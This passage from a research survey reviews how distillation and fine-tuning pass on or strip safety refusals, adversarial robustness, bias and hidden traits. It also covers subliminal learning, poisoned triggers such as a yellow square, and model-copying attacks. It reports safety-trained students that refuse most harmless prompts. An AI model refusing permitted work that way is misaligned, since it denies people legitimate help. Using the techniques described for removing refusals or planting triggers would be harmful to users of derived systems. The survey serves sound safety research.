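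Often the student is a smaller chat model that already refuses harmful requests because of its own safety training. Distillation on harmless data can weaken those refusals, as Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled larger chat models into smaller ones of the same family with LoRA, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. In one version the training text had the model's usual chat format, with markers for each speaker's turn, and in the other it was plain text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each student fulfilled when tested in chat format:

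| Student | Benchmark | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

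In Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, the largest safety losses occurred only when teacher and student both used the chat format. When only the student's text had the chat markers, Llama fulfilled 13.4% of the HarmBench requests and Gemma 18.3% of those in SORRY-Bench, both close to their starting rates. These results suggest that the student's format is not the main cause of the losses, contrary to the researchers' conclusion.

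The damage may not require imitation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in chat format, without a teacher, raised Gemma's figure on SORRY-Bench to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did. For Llama on HarmBench, fine-tuning gave 22.5%, less than distillation did, so the teacher does seem to have made things worse in that case.

### Small models trained from scratch, compressed or distilled

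A developer who needs a small model can train one from scratch, compress a larger one or distil one. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared all three. They scored models on judging whether actions are ethical, handling private information, coping with altered or unfamiliar text, and avoiding stereotypes and biased preferences:

| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
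|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M, from scratch | 51.5 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| MobiLlama 500M, from scratch | 55.8 | 32.3 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| H2O-Danube3 500M, from scratch | 61.9 | 29.0 | 56.9 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, from scratch | 65.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4-bit GPTQ | 78.6 | 40.4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, unchanged | 80.1 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 30.0 | 54.9 |
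| Qwen 2.5 3B, distilled from 7B | 82.1 | 41.4 | 69.9 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, the teacher | 83.8 | 41.5 | 67.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |

The quantized 1.5-billion-parameter model has the highest average, and its weights need about 0.75 GB, compared with 1 GB for a half-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Fairness accounts for a good part of its lead, but without fairness it still averages 62, compared with 53 for the best of the four small models. Compressing the largest model that fits isn't necessarily the best choice, though. The fairness score falls from 72 for the unquantized 1.5B model to 30 for the 3B one, and a 4-bit version of the 3B model averages only 56.

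The evidence for distillation comes from a single student, a 3B model whose average score rose by 1.6 points after it was trained on a set of general instructions called Alpaca. Rounding the same model to 4 bits with GPTQ, without distillation, raised its average by 1.2 points. The 3B model also scored higher than its teacher on robustness and fairness before distillation, so imitating the teacher is an unlikely explanation for further gains there. Fine-tuning the 3B model on Alpaca without a teacher would have shown how much the data contributed. None of these scores measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

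### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

Refusals matter more in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, because these models can help more capably with harmful tasks. The best-known distilled reasoning models come from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. R1 itself had safety training on 106,000 prompts, but DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models.

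In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.3 70B with a student made by training it to imitate R1. The student gave a smaller share of safe responses on all four of their tests. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts that violate government or company policies, the share fell from 52.9% to 46.0%, and on requests to run harmful code it fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. The student was less safe on these two tests than both the original Llama and R1, which scored 51.6% and 49.6%. A blend of the two models would score between them, so some of the loss probably comes from the retraining itself, which taught new behaviour without maintaining the old refusals.

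The loss can be much larger on prompts designed to get around refusals. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that 80% of such attacks failed against ordinary chat models but 20% failed against their distilled reasoning versions, though reasoning models generally did better at mathematics.

Students may also pick up the teacher's habits of refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama student how to commit identity theft and supplied the first sentence of its reasoning. When that sentence said that "someone is asking" how to do it, the model refused in all 15 runs. When the sentence described the model as trying to figure out how someone might do it, the model nearly always complied. The same sentences had similar effects on the Qwen student, which suggests that both inherited the pattern from R1. But the second sentence already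 sounds like the start of an answer, so it might also make models with other teachers comply. Testing such a model would help show whether the pattern comes from R1.

### Teaching the students to refuse

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, tried to restore refusals with 15,000 extra examples. They gave R1 harmful requests with an instruction to look for risks and refuse where these were clear, kept only the responses that contained an explicit refusal, and fine-tuned the R1 students on them. The table gives the share of prompts in XSTest that the models fully refused:

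| Student | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32B | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

The 7B model refuses nearly nine in ten harmless prompts, so it is hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' description of the extra refusals as slight. The cause is probably the added data, in which every request was harmful and every response was a refusal, so none of the examples showed the students when to answer. Average scores on mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Two other safety-trained versions of the 7B student have a milder form of it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in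 Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 1.6%.

A student model doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's excessive caution. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students showed no such tendency, plausibly because the method applies the teacher's signal locally instead of imitating everything the teacher does.

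The source of the safety examples also matters. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), an R1 student became 25.3% safer after training on data from Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, but its reasoning got worse. Zhang and colleagues avoided that loss, perhaps because R1 had written both the original training data and the added examples.

Training on refusals can even make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. One proposed explanation is that the students amplified the teacher's flaws, although jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. Another is that training overwrote the students' earlier safety behaviour, which fits the safety losses that Budathoki and colleagues saw with harmless data.

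Conversely, a student can keep too much of its earlier behaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied students that had learned from a teacher to reason about safety rules. They remained less safe than the teacher, and some of their unsafe answers resembled those of the model they started from. Generating several answers and discarding those most similar to the starting model's made the students safer.

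### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might hope to control what a student inherits by reading the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this can fail, in an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, with these steps:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
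2. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of these responses without the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions.

The student often names cats more frequently than before. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a model's output on a number prompt is 2w and its cat score is 3w, where w is a single weight. Fine-tuning the teacher to like cats raises w from 0 to 0.1, which also changes its number output to 0.2. A student that starts at w = 0 and learns to output 0.2 must also raise w to 0.1, which raises its cat score to 0.3. In a model with different initial weights, number outputs may depend on a different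 weight, in which case learning them would not change the cat score.

The same reasoning works for many weights. Let the student start at θ₀ and the teacher have weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. If the matrix J describes how outputs on the number prompts respond to changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η on half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

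Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. This concerns the weights as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait passes on.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the shared initialisation is really necessary. They used small language models, Pythia and OLMo, for which versions with different initial weights or training data exist. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and the median rise in those runs:

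| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
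| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between models that share no initial weights, but the effect is much weaker than between models that do. In Pythia models, the strongest transfers between different models tended to need long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Some of the signal in "subliminal" learning is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only their frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

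When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage in passing on the teacher's animal preference. The preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities cover every possible next word, including "bear", even if the text never mentions an animal. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

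Transfer through numbers is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student, with Qwen's default system prompt in place, on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. In the best setting, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, however, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

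Both studies focus on harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so they provide little evidence about how strongly a dangerous trait would pass on. They do show that filtering the text is not enough, especially when teacher and student are versions of the same model. Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait may also miss related traits, which *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found can become more likely too.

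### Leaving unwanted knowledge behind

Distillation can also remove unwanted skills. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing a skill, but the knowledge often stays in the weights, and a little fine-tuning brings the skill back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied such methods to a model's Korean and its multiplication and division, then distilled the unlearned model into a student with random initial weights. The student also lacked the skill, and it relearned it substantially more slowly than the unlearned model did.

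A student that imitates the teacher's outputs learns little of the hidden knowledge that no longer affects them. The student starts from random weights because a copy of the original model would already contain that knowledge. Training a new model from scratch makes the method expensive. The lower toxicity of GPT-2's distilled students may be a milder case of the same effect.

### Robust teachers for image classifiers

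Robustness to adversarial examples passes to a student only partly. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that students can absorb much of a robust teacher's resistance even from unaltered images, but that some end up far less robust than the teacher. The method it proposes therefore attacks the student during training. In the notation used earlier for distillation, its loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p(x)) + α · T² · KL(q_T(x) ‖ p_T(x + δ))

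where δ is the disturbance, within the limit ε, that most increases the student's error. The first term trains the student on the true label of the clean image x. The second compares the student's output on the attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean one. If the teacher gives a clean photograph of a husky 90% for dog and 9% for wolf, the student should give about the same probabilities after the attack. Students trained this way had higher robust accuracy than similar networks with ordinary adversarial training, and often higher clean accuracy as well.

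A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classes a teacher with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 as bad and another with 56.94% as good. A small student may be unable to reproduce everything a very strong teacher does. Developers therefore can't rely on a teacher's own robust accuracy when choosing one, and need to test the student itself under attack.

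### Reasoning in fewer tokens

Reasoning models are expensive to run because they write so much before they answer, and some developers train them to reason more briefly. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested what else this changes. Their widest comparison uses Qwen3-8B. L1 is a training method that they class as distillation based on reinforcement learning, and TokenSkip drops tokens from the reasoning. The safety-aware method is their own and trains on preferences between answers:

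| Version | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Accuracy across 29 languages | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1 (Exact) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| Prompt to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| Safety-aware training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

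L1 made the model less safe while improving its accuracy across languages and its recognition of unanswerable questions. The 10-point fall in safe responses, measured on 400 requests, is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in completed harmful tasks is less certain because that test has only 176 tasks, all variants of 44 base tasks. The smaller falls in safe responses under TokenSkip and safety-aware training could also be due to chance.

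The measure that gets worse varies by model. Applying L1 to DeepScaleR-1.5B barely changed the share of safe responses (21.5% before, 20.3% after), but the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. Safety can also improve. With safety-aware training, a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later R1 gave safe responses to 82.2% of harmful requests, up from 71.5%.

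## Transfer learning: what a model inherits from the one it was built on

A fine-tuned model starts with the original model's weights, whereas a distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs. The fine-tuned model therefore begins with everything the original has learned, including its flaws, and keeps whatever the new training doesn't change.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to show how a flaw can survive. The model gives an input with features x the probability σ(w · x), where σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A training step of size η on an example with label y changes the weights by

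−η · (σ(w · x) − y) · x

This change is always a multiple of x, so a weight stays the same if its feature is zero in every new example. Suppose the original model recognises dogs, with a weight of 1 for floppy ears and 2 for a chain-link fence, and the new photographs contain no fences. Fine-tuning may raise the floppy-ear weight to 3, but the fence weight stays at 2, so a fence will still push the derived model towards "dog". Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, would barely help. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, it removes about 1% of a weight in 10,000 steps.

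What a model inherits also depends on which layers the developer retrains. If the developer freezes all but the last layer, the derived model computes the same features as the original and can only combine them differently. Retraining every layer can correct bad features, but it can also overwrite good ones, which is how chat models stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

### When adversarial robustness survives

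In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided adversarially trained image classifiers into 17 blocks and retrained some of the blocks on ordinary images. Robust accuracy held when they retrained only the last few blocks, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more. This suggests that the robustness comes mainly from the features the earlier layers compute.

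They then moved classifiers to new tasks by retraining only the last layer, again on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the stepwise PGD attack:

| Original's data and new task | Original's training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) | Ordinary | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) | Adversarial | 72.05% | 17.70% |
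| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 (ε = 5) | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 (ε = 5) | Adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 (ε = 5) | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 (ε = 5) | Adversarial | 68.88% | 15.21% |

Some robustness carried over without any adversarial training on the new task, but clean accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points. Networks with adversarial training on the new task reached 45.84%, 53.11% and 29.54% under the same attacks, so the frozen features gave only about 40% to 50% of that robustness. Freezing worked best when there were few images per class. With more images, fine-tuning on attacked images gave more robustness but took three times as long.

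To recover some clean accuracy, Shafahi and colleagues also retrained the whole network with a penalty for changing its features:

loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖

Here z(x) is the derived model's features just before its last layer, z₀(x) is the original's features on the same image, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a negligible λ gave 89.07% accuracy on clean images but 0.61% under attack. A λ of 0.0025 gave 81.90% and 15.42%, and 0.005 gave 79.35% and 17.61%. The researchers write that the method keeps the original's robustness and comes close to the clean accuracy of ordinary features (83.05%), but no single setting quite does both.

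### Robust originals and ordinary accuracy

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that robust originals often make more accurate derived models, which seems to conflict with the loss of clean accuracy. The researchers adapted ImageNet classifiers to 12 tasks. When they retrained only the last layer, the robust originals had the higher average accuracy on all 12, though on three tasks the lead was under 0.3 points. In classifying types of aircraft, accuracy was 44.24% with a robust original and 38.52% with an ordinary one. Retraining all layers narrowed most of the gaps. The robust originals were worse at ImageNet. In one architecture, adversarial training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.08% to 97.27%.

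One reason for the different results is that Salman and colleagues chose the best strength of adversarial training for each task, which was weak for most tasks. Their two largest gains, both with frozen layers, were on CIFAR-100 (from 60.08% to 81.16%) and CIFAR-10 (from 81.29% to 95.50%). These gains may also reflect weak baselines, because the ordinary ImageNet model in the 2019 experiments reached 72.84% and 90.49% on the same tasks. More importantly, they measured only clean accuracy after transfer, so a developer can't conclude from their results that the more accurate derived models are also robust.

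Developers who need robustness can use adversarial training during fine-tuning, but the results still depend on the original model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) calls robust pre-training the "clear winner" when resources for fine-tuning are limited. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuning a model without robust pre-training interferes with learning the new task early on, and that on hard tasks the model may hardly learn it at all. Varying the attack strength ε on a schedule during training prevented this across six pre-trained models and five datasets.

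Robustness may also change during ordinary fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of 231 models, starts from the hypothesis that pre-trained features are more robust, and that a model loses robustness as it learns fragile features specific to the new task. If so, a developer could keep more robustness by stopping early, but would lose some accuracy.

### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

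Most pre-trained classifiers have had no adversarial training, and Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Efficiency*, asked whether building on them makes a model easier to attack. They fine-tuned all layers of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained the same architectures from scratch on enough extra images to reach the same accuracy. Then they ran 40 steps of PGD on each test image and counted the steps at which the network was still right. PubFig83 is a set of photographs of famous people, and Swin is a second architecture, used alongside ResNet-18:

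| Task | Images, fine-tuned | Images, scratch | Steps, fine-tuned | Steps, scratch | Steps, scratch, estimated for the smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,850 | 4,000 | 1.00 | 3.58 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (Swin) | 180 | 28,000 | 0.11 | 3.22 | 0.05 |
| TinyImageNet | 4,700 | 20,000 | 3.64 | 14.03 | 5.6 |
| PubFig83 | 2,800 | 3,680 | 0.41 | 1.83 | 1.7 |

The fine-tuned networks failed sooner in all four comparisons, but they had seen fewer images of the new task. The last column roughly estimates the effect of this difference. Liu and colleagues separately trained networks on selected subsets of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, these networks failed after an average of 1.33 steps with 1,180 images and 17.60 with 40,000. If the number of steps grows as a power of the number of images, these two points give an exponent of 0.73, and cutting the scratch network's data from 4,000 images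 to 1,850 would reduce its 3.58 steps to about 2.0.

By this estimate, the smaller dataset could explain all of the difference for Swin, about 80% of it on TinyImageNet, 60% on CIFAR-10 and very little on PubFig83. The PubFig83 face data are therefore the best evidence that pre-training itself does harm. The estimate is crude, because accuracy also rose with the number of images and the researchers had picked the most useful images for each subset. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, also found that the robustness of fine-tuned classifiers varies with sample size and the kind of data. A developer usually has one fixed dataset, so it would be more useful to compare the two networks after training them on the same images, letting their accuracy differ.

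The step counts also raise doubts about the attack. In the 2019 experiments, PGD with the same limit of ε = 8 cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.01% to 0.00%. Yet a network that Liu and colleagues trained on all of TinyImageNet, without any defence, stayed correct for an average of 36.93 of the 40 steps. Its accuracy was 59.82%, so an average over all test images could hardly exceed 24 steps. Presumably they counted only images that the network classified correctly at the start, and the attack failed on most of those.

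Gradient masking could produce such a result. When a network's predictions are extremely confident, the gradient of its loss can become too small for PGD to use. Shafahi and colleagues saw this when they added five layers on top of ordinary ImageNet features. Accuracy was 6.61% under PGD but zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which avoids the problem. Running that attack on the networks in *No Free Efficiency* would show whether the fine-tuned ones are weaker or only give PGD better gradients.

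The fine-tuned networks also revealed more about their training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses from a model's output whether a given image was in its training set. Liu and colleagues set the attack to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of images outside the training set, so blind guessing would identify 0.1% of the training images. Using the model's confidence, the attack identified 0.21% for the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network and 0.05% for the one trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 0.75% and 0.13%. These leaks are small, and they again depend on the amount of training data. The attack identified 0.02% for networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 and 0.16% for those trained on 1,180 selected images. The PubFig83 figures mean little, because that test set has 830 images and 0.1% of them is less than one.

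How much a derived model retains may also depend on how developers trained the original. The same study fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter mathematics models on film reviews and compared their average scores on seven mathematics tests before and after. The score of a conventionally trained Qwen model fell by about one point. The scores of two models trained with a simpler form of reinforcement learning fell from 53.9 to 47.5 and from 53.7 to 20.8. These were finished models that differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference in training was responsible.

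### Bias after fine-tuning on balanced data

A developer can check a small fine-tuning dataset for bias much more easily than the huge one behind the original model. Whether that check is enough to avoid bias in the adapted model depends partly on which layers the developer retrains. Salman and colleagues showed this in 2022 experiments. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct, so the original model learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the model to new tasks whose images had no squares, and measured how often adding a square turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

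With frozen layers, the square caused more errors on every new task than in models built on a clean original. Retraining all layers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The number of squares in the original data made no clear difference after transfer, so a few altered images can be enough. The researchers also added squares at random to the new training images, which teaches the model that a square is unrelated to the class. This removed the bias when they retrained all layers, but only part of it when most were frozen, probably because the frozen features mix the square with useful information.

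More realistic biases also carried over. The researchers trained an original model to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA portraits in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on women only, half of them old. The fine-tuned model still tended to label men as old, whether or not all layers had been retrained. With frozen layers, the bias persisted even after fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age. Ordinary ImageNet models also pass on such associations. These models associate yellow circles with tennis balls, and drawing a yellow circle on CIFAR-10 images shifted the predictions of fine-tuned models but not those of models trained from scratch, even though CIFAR-10 has no tennis-ball class.

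Experiments on text classifiers point the other way. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Reducing RoBERTa's association between occupations and pronouns before fine-tuning barely changed this. A model that started from random weights, without pre-training, had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations (correlation 0.93). In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. A large reduction in RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning was associated with a rise of only 0.5%.

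These results are compatible because the researchers tested different situations. The biographies contained much the same stereotypes as RoBERTa's pretraining text, and there were enough biographies to teach those stereotypes to a model that started with none. In the image experiments, the new data either lacked the association or contradicted it, so any bias had to come from the original model.

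Pre-training still matters in the biography experiments. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women within each occupation, the gaps in the pre-trained model hardly changed. They found that simple changes like this worked only in models without pre-training. Balancing the numbers doesn't change the wording of the biographies, which a pre-trained model may already associate with men or women.

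*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) confirms that fine-tuned image models can inherit bias, but reports that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data correct it, often with almost no loss of performance. Together with the yellow-square experiment, this suggests that the new data should include examples that contradict the inherited association, and that the developer should retrain enough layers for the model to learn from them. To choose those examples, the developer has to know which association to look for.

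### Many systems on one base model

When many developers build on the same public model, their systems can make the same mistakes. Suppose three employers use different screening models, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the models' errors are independent, all three reject 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants, compared with 100 in 1,000 if their errors are identical. Each model's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no employer would notice the difference by testing only its own system.

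*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this "outcome homogenization" and found that sharing training data reliably makes it worse, with larger effects on individuals than on groups. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes related theoretical work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker alone and still leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because the errors coincide.

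A shared base also helps attackers. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu and colleagues tried to copy classifiers by training a new network on their outputs for 1,000 images. A copy of the fine-tuned face classifier that started from random weights agreed with it on 18.3% of test images. Starting the copy from the public ImageNet model that the classifier was built on raised agreement to 53.3%. When the face classifier had been trained from scratch, starting the copy from the public model lowered agreement from 35.8% to 29.9%. The attack needed about 100,000 queries, because the copy trained on about 100 altered versions of each image and each version needed its own query. An attacker who can put altered images into a popular model's pre-training data could do more harm, because a hidden trigger like the yellow square may then work against many systems built on that model.

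Repairs can be inherited in the same way. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a language model to be less biased, then giving it a new final layer and fine-tuning it on another task without further precautions against bias. The paper reports that this can reduce bias in the fine-tuned models on tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations. The method that did little for RoBERTa adjusted only its word representations, which may be why fine-tuning left the gaps almost unchanged. A repaired base model helps systems already built on the old one only if their developers repeat the fine-tuning.

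## Fine-tuning a safety-trained language model on harmless data

A company that wants its own chatbot usually starts with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, then fine-tunes it on questions and answers from its own business. This data typically contains no harmful requests or refusals. The fine-tuned model still tends to refuse harmful requests less often than the original, whether the data comes from one developer or many federated clients. Estimates of how many refusals are lost range from almost none to most.

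The best-known early experiments are by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of general instructions with answers. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Before and after, they sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5:

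| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

These losses came from a single pass through the data, and the researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. The loss was consistently larger for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. A few deliberately harmful training examples can remove far more refusals, but harmless data alone still caused these smaller losses.

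### Forgetting

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, because fine-tuning changes the weights that refusals depend on and the new data contains no requests that it should refuse. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the Alpaca and Dolly questions, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers increased the share of harmful requests it fulfilled by much less than training on the datasets' answers, and one pass through the Dolly questions with its own answers lowered that share. The damage therefore seems to come from new content rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

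A short calculation shows why a model's own answers do so little. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Training on y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log π(y|x). Averaged over answers drawn from the model itself, this direction is

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. At the start of training, the model's own answers pull the weights in no particular direction on average, while somebody else's answers do.

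The experiment may be flawed because Fraser and colleagues describe their open models as instruction-tuned but link to versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, Alpaca may have raised the share of fulfilled requests by teaching the models to answer questions, since they would have had little safety training to lose.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of what the model learned about harm intact. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models safety training until they answered almost no harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards the models answered up to 85.7% of harmful requests. The researchers measured how strongly the activations after each layer favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the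 signal for answering now grew earlier and became stronger. Adding a fixed refusal-style prefix halved the number of harmful answers without changing the weights. This would be hard to explain if the models no longer recognised harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to sharpness, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the probability of a refusal. In part of the last layer, fine-tuning raised sharpness 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. However, the rise could be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. If p is the probability of the next word in a refusal, the gradient of log p is roughly proportional to 1 − p, and sharpness depends on the square of the gradient. A fall in p from 99% to 96.7% makes 1 − p 3.3 times as large, enough to raise sharpness 11-fold. Anything that makes a model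 less likely to refuse would therefore raise sharpness.

### Conflict between answering and refusing

The other cause that Qi and colleagues propose is a tension between helpfulness and refusal. Every example in a set like Alpaca rewards the model for answering, which may make it more likely to answer requests that it should decline. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for this tension by comparing the gradient for refusing a harmful request with the gradients for mathematics and programming examples. The cosine similarity fluctuated around zero and was negative more often than positive, so many training steps that improved performance on the task also made refusals less likely.

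Guo and colleagues found that high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples all did about the same damage. If gradient conflict were the main cause, the low-conflict examples should have done little. But the models lost so many refusals after 100 examples of any kind that the choice of examples may not have been able to make much difference.

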